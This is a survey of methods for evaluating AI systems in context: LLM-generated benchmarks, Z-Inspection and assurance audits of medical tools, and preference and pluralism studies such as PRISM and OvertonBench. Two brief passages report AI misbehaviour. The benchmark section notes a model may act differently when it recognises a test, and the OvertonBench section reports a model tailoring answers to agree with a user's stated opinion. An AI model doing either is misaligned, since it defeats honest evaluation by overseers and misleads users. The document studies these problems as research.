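Language models wrote the conversations in all three projects, following instructions that specified the kind of situation. ImpactBench's own experts rated 81.4% of a sample of its conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and 70.9% as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model. ImpactBench's failure rates therefore don't measure how often a chatbot writes essays for students in ordinary use.

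Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran some scenarios with and without the instructions to provoke a failure. The judge found failures in 39.8% of conversations with the instructions and 35.9% without them. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the instructions may explain few of the failures. In 20 of their 33 assessments, the outside experts considered the examples an adequate test of the metric. They were unsure in ten and said no in three.

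The dilemmas are further from ordinary use. A real assistant that suspects fraud in a drug trial can ask for more evidence or refer the matter to a supervisor, but AIRiskDilemmas allows only the two actions that Claude wrote. A random pair of values can also produce a request that hardly anyone would make. Some unrealistic scenarios are acceptable when the aim is to find gaps in a specification, because one realistic example is enough to justify a clearer rule, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often users will run into those gaps. A model may also behave differently if it recognises an artificial scenario as a test.

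Real conversations would avoid some of these problems, and WildBench, a benchmark from 2024, uses requests from actual users. But few users raise the exact conflict an evaluator wants to study, and those who do will phrase it differently to each chatbot. With simulated users, an evaluator can put ten models through nearly the same conversation, but won't know how many real people would ever have it.

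## How do experts assess one system in its setting?

Suppose two hospitals buy the same triage system. In one, a senior nurse checks every low-priority rating and can change it. In the other, that nurse's post is vacant, and nobody checks the system's ratings before patients start waiting. The system would get the same benchmark scores in both hospitals, but its use is much easier to justify in the first.

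Experts assess a system in its setting by reading the documents, interviewing the people involved and weighing what they find in a structured way. In a hospital, they would examine how well staff manage without the system, because that partly determines whether the hospital should use it at all. They would check contracts, professional rules and the law to establish who answers for an error, and find out whether the hospital offers an alternative to patients who refuse a machine's assessment. Asking a language model these questions would not provide evidence about the hospital, however fluent the replies.

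### ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list

The European Commission's expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) in 2020. It turns the group's seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The questions cover, for example, how well the system would resist a cyberattack and whether people with different abilities can use it. A web version gives recommendations at the end. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical requirements, calls ALTAI a significant step.

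An organisation can use ALTAI without hiring anyone, and the answers can show where it should look more closely. But every system gets the same questions, even though those about cyberattacks matter little for a device with no network connection. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) also object that the list is static, although AI systems change over time. They add that the guidelines behind it don't distinguish a system still in design from one already in use.

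A more basic objection is that developers grade themselves and nobody checks their answers. A developer can claim that clinicians understand the system's explanations without having asked any. Self-grading can also penalise honesty. A careful team will find and report more problems than a careless one, so a reader who compares their answers may prefer the worse system.

### How Z-Inspection works

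In 2018, Zicari and others began work on Z-Inspection, a process in which a team of experts applies the EU requirements to a particular system. The original paper, *Z-Inspection®* (2021), describes it as the first process, to its authors' knowledge, for assessing trustworthy AI in practice. It has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve.

In the set-up phase, the organisers check whether any expert has a conflict of interest. They then put together a team from several disciplines and agree on the scope of the assessment, which includes the organisations and people around the system as well as the software. If a conflict emerges later, the team records it and tells whoever asked for the assessment.

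The assess phase starts with socio-technical scenarios, which describe the system in use. They cover its aim, the people involved and their expectations, the steps of their work, and the technology. The experts treat what the developers say about the system as claims and look for evidence that supports or contradicts them.

They then list possible problems in their own words. A doctor might write that patients will panic, a lawyer that nobody has obtained valid consent, and an engineer that the system doesn't report its uncertainty. Next, the team maps each problem to the EU's four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements. In this example, all three problems could come under transparency. The mapping gives the experts a common vocabulary and pushes them to agree on what each problem is about. They check the claims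 against the requirements and may repeat the phase several times before settling on a final list.

In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations to the people responsible for the system. If necessary, it also plans "ethical maintenance", Zicari and colleagues' term for regular checks that the system still meets the requirements. The main result is a list of problems, reasons and recommendations rather than a score.

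### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues describe how a team applied the process to a system that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency line for signs of cardiac arrest. Bystanders need to start chest compressions as soon as the heart stops, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without them, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on the same system. The city's dispatchers were missing about a quarter of cases. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg of Copenhagen's emergency medical services led a project with a start-up, which trained the system on recordings of calls from 2014. Dispatchers have used it since autumn 2020.

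The assessment team included philosophers, cardiologists and other clinicians, legal researchers, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. It asked separately whether the system is trustworthy and whether its use is trustworthy. The distinction matters because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, so even a good detector can produce many false alarms.

In an invented example, 80 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest. The system detects 68 of them but also gives false alerts in 1% of the other 9,920 calls, or about 99. Its accuracy is 98.9%, slightly below the 99.2% of a system that never gives an alert and so detects no arrests. If dispatchers act on every alert, they will tell about 99 callers to start chest compressions on someone whose heart is beating. The system adds nothing if they act only on alerts that confirm what they already suspect.

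*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the system gave no explanation of its predictions. An explanation might help a dispatcher recognise a false alarm, but reading it takes time while a patient may be dying. The Z-Inspection term for a conflict like this, in which serving one value compromises another, is "tension". The lack of an explanation also makes it harder to decide who is responsible when a dispatcher overrules a correct alert.

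An experiment can provide some of the evidence. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen on whether machine learning affects how well dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest. But no trial can determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each life saved.

Zicari and colleagues call their work a self-assessment that independent experts conducted jointly with the system's main stakeholder. Blomberg, who led the project and the trial, is one of the 40 people who wrote the assessment. The team needed his knowledge of the system, but his role makes the assessment less independent. The paper is a first account of an assessment still under way, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of whether it improved the service.

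Another Z-Inspection team examined a deep-learning system in a hospital in Brescia, Italy. According to *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (2022), the radiology department started using it experimentally in December 2020, before the assessment began. In both cities, the experts arrived after the main design decisions had been made.

### A genetic risk tool for diabetes

Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, used Z-Inspection at an earlier stage, on a prototype from Seoul National University called XPRS. It explains polygenic risk scores, which estimate how much a person's genes affect their risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. In its simplest form, such a score is a weighted sum:

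score = Σ_j β_j × g_j

Here g_j is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that a person has of genetic variant j, and β_j is a weight from large studies of people with and without the disease. A score can combine thousands of variants, so the total doesn't show which ones matter. XPRS divides the total among genes and variants using Shapley values, which split a result between the factors that produced it. For a simple sum with independent variants, the contribution of variant j is β_j × (g_j − average g_j). For example, if β_j is 0.2 and people have 0.6 copies on average, the variant adds 0.28 to the score of a patient with two copies, compared with the average.

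This breakdown can be mathematically correct and still not help a patient decide what to do, because it leaves out weight, diet, exercise and smoking, which people may be able to change.

The experts worked in three groups: seven people on ethics, law and human rights, five on medicine, and two on technology. The groups first analysed the tool separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then exchanged drafts. They found tensions such as these:

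| Problem | Tension | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians may not understand charts of genes and variants | Detail against ease of use in a short consultation | Separate explanations for clinicians and patients |
| The tool may be unreliable for people unlike those in its data | Hidden risks against so many warnings that clinicians ignore them | State the confidence of each prediction and warn about unfamiliar cases |
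| The tool may use more genetic data than it needs | Accuracy against privacy | Compare accuracy with different amounts of data |
| Accuracy may fall over time | Harm from a poor tool against delays in care | Notify those responsible and suspend the tool below a set accuracy |

The medical group's first concern was that the developers hadn't defined who would use the tool's score, at what point in a patient's care, or for which decision. The developers claimed that XPRS would improve communication between clinicians and patients, but they hadn't tested this with either. The group concluded that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use. They also wanted minimum levels of accuracy and reliability but didn't say what these should be.

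The ethics group asked whether people could refuse DNA testing and whether those who agreed could choose how much to learn about their genes. These questions concern what ethicists call the right not to know. The answers depend on how a health service would offer the test, not on XPRS itself. A national screening programme could involve millions of people.

Beuthan and colleagues report that the project's priorities changed, but they do not report a redesigned tool. The discussions strengthened the case for making good explanations a central goal of the design, and the researchers now plan to study whether the explanations improve users' understanding and decisions. Until they do, there is little evidence that the assessment improved XPRS. But starting early let the experts question the amount of genetic data before a clinic had built its procedures around it, and such procedures tend to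 persist once established.

### Adding a human rights assessment

Z-Inspection doesn't normally cover the law in detail, so Beuthan and colleagues combined it with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA has four steps: analysing the risks in context, involving stakeholders, assessing the impact, and planning how to reduce it. Assessors judge how serious an impact is by how severe and likely it is, how many people it affects, and how hard it is to reverse.

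The team had limited time, so it used ChatGPT to draft the risk analysis. The ethics group then had to correct errors and adapt general statements to the case. Beuthan and colleagues still found the draft useful because it raised points they had not discussed. The group selected four areas of concern: physical and mental integrity and dignity, privacy, equality, and children.

The human rights assessment considered effects outside the consultation room. For example, an insurer or employer might want to use the scores, and a child's score could affect how the child sees themselves for years. The group also considered benefits, such as better diagnosis in places with few doctors, as part of a human right to health.

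The team did not involve everyone whose rights it discussed. Beuthan and colleagues mention experts in healthcare, genomics, ethics, law and AI, but no patient representatives, although some had taken part in Copenhagen. They use "stakeholder" only for those who own the tool's development and deployment, which is much narrower than the ISO/IEC definition.

### A prototype for outside assessors

Na Yeon Kim and Seunggeun Lee, who created XPRS, belonged to the medical group that assessed it. Their involvement makes sense when the aim is to improve a design, and the group still reached an unfavourable conclusion. But a buyer or regulator may want a judgement from people with no stake in the tool.

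Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a process for this. They take the term "assurance" from accounting, where it covers the way a company produces its records as well as the records themselves. They set five requirements for an assurance process:

- it examines both how people built the system and what resulted
- it covers every stage of the system's life and everyone involved
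- it gives assessors clear instructions
- it produces concrete recommendations
- there is evidence that it is usable and effective

An assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage, from deciding which problem to solve to monitoring the finished system, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a table of criteria to rate many aspects of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each aspect gets one rating for the process and another for the outcome.

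Finally, the whole system receives one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge the system, so a company can't avoid a bad grade by withholding its files. This fits the "verifiable" part of the ISO/IEC definition. The other three grades mean that the system falls short of basic expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice.

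Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, and seven about a system to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The labelling project began because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. Its designers hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one of them said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the system affected people but had no way to find out.

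A test of the model alone would probably have missed these serious problems. However, Kim and colleagues collected no data, code or performance results for either system, so they tried out only the interview-based part of the process. An assessor with so little access would probably have to give the lowest grade. Kim and colleagues also didn't interview anyone in need of housing, although the process is meant to include the people a system affects.

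Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance gave their opinions of the process after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it was comprehensive and easy to learn, but none had used it. One found it less suitable for general-purpose AI systems, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. PwC, an accounting firm, sponsors the research centre that funded the work. Accounting firms could sell this kind of assessment, which is a reason to want independent trials.

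### Cost

The interviews lasted one to two hours each, so a single round with the seven people in the housing case took seven to 14 hours. Kim and colleagues recommend an assessment after each of seven stages if possible, which would take 49 to 98 hours of interviews with the same people, plus time to read documents and write reports. They suggest that organisations with little money start with the first stage, because early problems are usually cheaper to fix and people may later leave or forget what happened. Some participants suggested replacing interviews with emails, which would save time but make follow-up questions harder.

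Changes to a system can quickly make an assessment out of date. Ferrario points out that the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. In his triage example, the provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. Much of the technical evidence might apply to all of them, but an expert team would still have to check each institution's staffing, patients and arrangements for people who refuse. Rerunning an existing benchmark on a new model takes much less work.

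### Would two panels agree?

*Auditing of AI* (2024) notes that Z-Inspection helps experts from different fields reach agreement within one panel. A second panel might still reach different conclusions. A single team assessed XPRS, and a single research team tried out the assurance process, so neither study compares the judgements of two panels.

Different assessors may judge the same project differently. Some of the six experts in the assurance study thought that such inconsistency could cause errors. The criteria also leave room for interpretation. For example, a team is industry-leading on how well its project fits into an organisation's existing work if it has considered the question and has approval for its plan. The intermediate level is described in almost the same way, except that there is some room for improvement. Two assessors could easily disagree about which level fits a team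 that could have asked a few more people.

The XPRS case provides some indirect evidence, because all three groups raised concerns about explanations and mapped them to the EU requirements:

| Group | Concern | EU requirements chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and law | Quality of the explanation and whether people understand it | Accountability; technical robustness and safety |
| Medicine | Whether clinicians can use the charts | Transparency; technical robustness and safety |
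| Technology | Different explanations for doctors and patients | Transparency; human agency and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |

The ethics and technology groups chose no requirement in common. The ethics group did not choose transparency, although the EU guidelines include explainability in that requirement. The three concerns were not identical, and the ethics group noted that most problems could be mapped in several ways. But the total number of problems under each requirement would depend on which group did the mapping.

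The choice of experts can also affect which problems a panel notices. The technology group had only two members, so its findings depended heavily on what those two people knew. Both had worked on the Copenhagen assessment, as had at least one leader of each of the other two groups. Their experience probably made the work more efficient, but similar findings in Seoul and Copenhagen could partly reflect the same people's habits. A proper test of how the choice of experts affects the findings would need separate panels to assess the same system from the same evidence.

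*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to assess a similar emergency-call system in Wales. The researchers intended to interview people in the ambulance service and write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If their conclusions differed from those in Copenhagen, it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the panel, the method or the ambulance service.

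Two independent panels could also help estimate how many problems both had missed. Biologists use a similar calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. If panel A finds a problems, panel B finds b, and c are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / c

Suppose panel A finds 20 problems and panel B finds 15, and ten of them appear on both lists. Together they have found 25 different problems. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about five remain unfound. The formula assumes that the panels work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. In practice, both panels will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher. Someone would also have to decide when differently worded problems are the same.

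### Reasons that people can contest

Defenders of expert assessment can accept that panels will differ. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) describes Z-Inspection's "resistance to simplifications" as its strength and suggests that such assessments could prepare organisations for the administrative work of complying with the Act. It also cites research by Zicari and others reporting that the process improved alignment with ethical principles and increased trust among stakeholders. However, that research was done by people who developed the process, and greater trust doesn't show that a system is trustworthy.

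A stronger argument is that people can contest a reason more easily than a score. If a report gives XPRS 60 out of 100 for privacy, XPRS's developers can only say the number is too low. If the report says the tool may use more genetic data than it needs, they can test the claim by removing variants and measuring how much accuracy falls. A patient can also object that the gain in accuracy isn't worth the loss of privacy. When two panels disagree, their reasons may show whether they saw different evidence or gave different weight to the same value.

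A benchmark can also have this advantage if it publishes its criteria and transcripts, as ImpactBench does. People can contest only the parts of an assessment they can see. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use assessments mainly for show, and they suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would make companies more accountable.

Someone also has to be able to defend the reasons given. When the ethics group in the XPRS case discussed the risks ChatGPT had listed, no member could explain them or felt responsible for them, which made the list harder to review.

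## How are stakeholders' expectations found out, and what if they conflict?

Experts can list what patients might want from a system, but the list is a guess until somebody asks patients. Researchers mostly find out what people want in four ways: they show people a prototype and interview them, individually or in groups; they have people rate a model's answers; they send out surveys; or they ask a group to deliberate, which means discussing a question at length and hearing the reasons of people who disagree.

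Interviews can reveal worries that the researchers hadn't thought of, but they usually involve too few people to show how common those worries are. A survey with a good sample can show this, but only for worries listed on the questionnaire. Ratings of an AI system's answers show how people react to actual answers rather than to an abstract question, but not why. People may also give a wrong answer top marks without realizing it is wrong.

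The choice of method also affects the result. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how important it is that a model's answers are factual, fluent, creative and so on. They then had the same people talk to several models, choose a favourite, and rate how much each quality had mattered in their choice. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. The design of the task may explain part of the gap, but an evaluator relying on the survey alone would have formed a different picture of what these people want.

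### Looking for information around childbirth

In *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) studied what people expect of an AI system that answers questions about pregnancy and birth. They held four group discussions over Zoom with 24 people who lived within 100 miles of a large hospital in Michigan. Two groups had eleven people in total who were pregnant or had given birth in the past three years. The third had five clinicians, and the fourth had eight health workers, such as social workers and doulas, who support people through pregnancy and labour.

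Each group discussed the same four topics: where people look for information, how well messaging a clinic works, misinformation, and an AI tool. For the last topic, the researchers showed participants a drawing of the tool instead of having them use a working version. The tool matches a question to documents clinicians have checked. If it finds no match, it declines to answer and asks whether to forward the question to the user's clinician.

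One researcher then labelled passages in the transcripts without a fixed list of labels. The others joined in, merged overlapping labels, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They ended up with four themes:

- People want reassurance and the experiences of others like them as well as facts. They turned to social media even though they knew it contains misinformation, and some did so because clinicians had rushed them or not listened.
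- People disagree about what makes information credible. One participant trusted her clinician to follow the latest research, while another said that hospitals take a very long time to change their habits.
- People want to know who checked an answer, when, and what happens if it is wrong. Some also worried about privacy, and one asked whether a doctor might "use that against you" after seeing a question.
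- The tool should fit into the work of overloaded clinics rather than add to it.

Balloli and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". This requirement is close to "verifiable" in the ISO/IEC definition, but it comes from patients and the people who care for them. They also derive four things that evaluators should test besides accuracy. The failures in the last column are invented.

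| Target | What the system should do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of refusals | Offer a useful alternative when it declines to answer | It tells someone who is bleeding at night only that it can't help |
| Calibrated trust | Help users understand its scope and uncertainty | A user takes a general leaflet for a diagnosis |
| Self-advocacy | Help users ask clearer questions and state their goals | A user learns some facts but still doesn't know what to ask the midwife |
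| Emotional effect | Reassure users without undue persuasion | It calms someone who ought to ring the hospital |

Evaluators could assess refusals from transcripts, but they would have to observe real users to test self-advocacy. The health workers mentioned a checklist called BRAIN, which prompts patients to ask about benefits, risks, alternatives, their intuition, and what happens if they do nothing. An evaluator could count how many of these five points patients raise at their next appointment with and without the tool. Balloli and colleagues name the targets but don't provide metrics or thresholds.

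A study of this size is much better at finding concerns than at measuring how common they are. If 10% of people have a concern, a random sample of 24 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9^24) of including at least one of them. If 2% have it, the chance is only about 38%. The real chances are probably lower, because people don't always speak up in a group and the researchers recruited through Facebook groups and email lists. All the participants live in one part of the United States. Some of the study's proposals came directly from participants, while others are the researchers' interpretations of what participants said.

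Participants' expectations also conflicted. Some strongly wanted the tool to decline when it was unsure, but others wanted it to provide something in the meantime. Forwarding a question to a clinician helps a patient who wants to hear from one, but it may frighten a patient who thinks the question could get them reported to child protective services.

### What an average hides

Suppose 100 patients rate two versions of the tool out of 10. Version A automatically forwards every unanswered question to the clinic, and version B forwards nothing.

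| Invented ratings | 50 patients who trust the clinic | 50 patients who fear being reported | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Version B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

A has the higher mean, although half of the patients dislike it so much that they may stop asking questions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that the usual way of training models on human preferences treats this kind of variation as noise around an average. They describe a family of formulas that lets an evaluator decide how much inequality should count. If r_i is person i's rating and there are n people, then:

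overall rating = ((1/n) × Σ_i r_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α = 0, this is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, which is 4.2 for A and 5 for B, so B wins. When α is very large, only the lowest rating counts, and B wins by 5 to 2.

The formula assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, but Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings on a scale are hard to compare between people. Voting rules that use only rankings avoid this problem but have others. Adjusting α also wouldn't lead an evaluator to a third version that asks patients before it forwards their question, as the tool in the drawing did. To think of that version, an evaluator has to look at the two groups separately and find out why they disagree.

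### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues' dataset, PRISM, links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can look at groups separately. The participants were born in 75 countries, and the dataset includes samples matched to the census for the UK and the US. In late 2023 they had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two related to their values, and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the favourite.

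People largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it matters that a model shares their values, rating this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of models depended on who gave the ratings. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. But Kirk and colleagues found that personal differences in ratings persisted even when people asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

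They also simulated what would happen if a small group picked one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the US population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but its choice was worse for people who weren't white. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have preferred the white group's choice, so the problem in the invented example also appears in real ratings.

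Even the most popular model got the highest rating only 45% of the time when Americans saw it alongside three others, though that is well above the 25% expected by chance. People who preferred another model may still have liked this one, since someone who rates one model at 90 and another at 88 may be happy with either.

### Preferences nobody could express

Ratings can reveal people's preferences only among the answers they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a grieving user who would like a reply that appeals to their faith. If all the answers are secular, the user will pick the best secular one, and the data won't show that they wanted a religious one.

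The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, a third balanced them, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama model. The analysis covers two dimensions that account for much of the variation in values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on security, or "survival", to self-expression.

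In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side of both dimensions. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were much more alike. When they answered the same requests in English, they nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's scores. They leaned this way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

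The 41% figure probably makes the mismatch look larger than it is. Each person made only about seven choices per dimension, and even someone choosing at random would often land some way from the middle, so part of the variation between people is noise. The main analysis also leaves out cases where people preferred the default Llama answer, and in those cases a model's ordinary answer suited them best. Neither point explains why the models lean so consistently in one direction.

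Zhang and colleagues then collected a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. To offer people a wider choice, the researchers told one model to write a set of answers at once, representing diverse values. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

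At least ten people compared the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, so researchers can see where people disagree. Participants also explained 44% of their choices in their own words, giving reasons that ratings alone don't show.

### Three kinds of pluralism

If people want different things, it isn't obvious what a good model should do. For example, 70% of a country's people might think boxing should be legal while 30% would ban it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

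- A model has Overton pluralism if its answer presents all the reasonable views, here the case for each side. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective, such as that of a boxer or of a doctor who treats brain injuries.
- A model has distributional pluralism if its answers match those of a population. Over many runs, it would defend legal boxing about 70% of the time.

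The three definitions suit different uses. A student who wants to understand the debate needs the first, and a novelist writing a character may need the second. The third helps a researcher who uses a model to try out a survey, but it would be odd in an adviser, because each user would get one side of the argument at random. A single model may not be able to satisfy all three at once.

All three kinds of pluralism require someone to make a decision. Overton pluralism requires deciding which views are reasonable, and a model that treats a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one creates a false balance. Steerable pluralism requires choosing which perspectives to allow, and a model asked to speak for a whole group may fall back on stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires choosing a target population, and a model that matches it will express harmful views as often as that population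 does.

Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that training models on human preferences can reduce distributional pluralism. They gave several models survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of polls from many countries, and measured the distance between the models' answers and the public's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names GlobalOpinionQA as one of two widely used benchmarks for measuring distributional pluralism. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the American public grew from 0.36 to 0.52 after training on human preferences. By the same measure, the American and Japanese publics are only 0.26 apart. Nearly all the other comparisons went in the same direction, but the models are now old, and Sorensen and colleagues present the results as initial.

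### Testing whether a model covers the range of views

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built OvertonBench, a test of the first kind. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and gave each person three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

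Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. For each question:

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. For example, the researchers found six viewpoints on whether to tighten gun control or protect gun rights. An answer that covers only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) scores 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by the share of people who hold it, the same answer scores about 0.66. Counting viewpoints equally protects small groups, because leaving out a rare view lowers the score more than it would under proportional weighting.

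The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 did best. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raises the score to only 0.69. When viewpoints are weighted by popularity, an imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, more than every real model except DeepSeek V3.

A perfect score may be impossible, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. How models rank also depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on 15 questions about American politics but worst on the other 45 when viewpoints were weighted by popularity. An answer can seem neutral because it says very little. Across seven models, those that other people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41), but seven models are too few to establish this.

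Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but this overstates how well Gemini predicted them. They replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with Gemini's predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of each ranking was the same by design. Their published scores for all eight models give a rank correlation of only about 0.26 between Gemini's predictions and the human results. Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, whereas people ranked it seventh.

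Chatbot users may also see a narrower range of views than a benchmark suggests, because they often tell the chatbot their own opinions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits answers from online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers. Coverage fell when the model was given the user's opinion, which suggests that it was tailoring its answers to agree with the user.

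### When the model fills in the questionnaire

Many studies of cultural alignment give a model a questionnaire that people in different countries have answered, then look for the country whose answers are closest to the model's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the result can depend on trivial details. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study could therefore report that a model is closer to one culture than another because of the order of the options.

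The answer options offered to a model also affect the results. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so the forced choice alone would have been misleading. This doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, because a developer may have trained it to avoid such questions, and it could still favour some countries if it had to allocate scarce aid.

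Telling the models to answer like someone from a particular country didn't help much. Even with prompts optimised by software, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that whichever country the models represented, their answers stayed close to the middle of nearly every scale. This can mislead evaluators, because such a model will look well aligned with any country whose average is near the middle.

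Defenders of these tests can reply that people's answers also change with the format of a question. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in models' answers with differences between countries, not with how much the same format changes would shift people's answers, so they don't show that models are less consistent than humans. They accept that the tests may work in specific circumstances. They advise researchers to announce a study's design in advance and have others try to overturn the result. Varying the order and the options would also show whether a finding holds.

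This criticism applies to tests in which the model fills in the questionnaire. It doesn't affect what Kirk and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues learned by asking people, although those studies have gaps of their own.

### Whose expectations count?

Every sample leaves people out. PRISM includes only English speakers who do paid tasks online, and they are more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. Community Alignment covers more languages but only five countries. Matching a sample to the census corrects some of these imbalances, but not differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. A minority that makes up 2% of the population will also supply only about two people in a matched sample of 100. Researchers can recruit more people from such groups to hear a wider range of their views, then give each of their answers less weight when estimating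 what the whole population thinks.

Another objection is that some preferences shouldn't guide a system even if researchers measure them perfectly. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm users. Others want something that would leave someone else worse off. Evaluators still have to decide which expectations are legitimate, however many people they sample.

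Sorensen and colleagues would admit only reasonable answers and allow further restrictions for safety. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition is risky because a popular falsehood could meet it. Balloli and colleagues handle this better by separating the facts from the way a system presents them. Where there is a clear medical consensus, as on the safety of vaccines, they would vary the explanation for different audiences but not the conclusion. Real disagreement is then limited to questions such as diet during pregnancy, on which medical advice may be limited or differ between cultures.

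### What deliberation adds

Discussion lets people become better informed before they give their opinions. For *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) organised deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. The participants talked about text written by language models and their own concerns about AI systems. Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions can bring out "latent normative perspectives", meaning normative expectations that people may not have put into words before. A rating from 1 to 100 doesn't express these. Going to the groups directly also helps with small samples, because a general survey may include too few of their members.

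Later studies have used parts of this approach. In the childbirth study, the BRAIN checklist came up in the health workers' discussion, and the researchers turned it into a proposal for the tool. OvertonBench participants voted on one another's statements. This method works with more than a thousand people, but it doesn't let them answer an objection.

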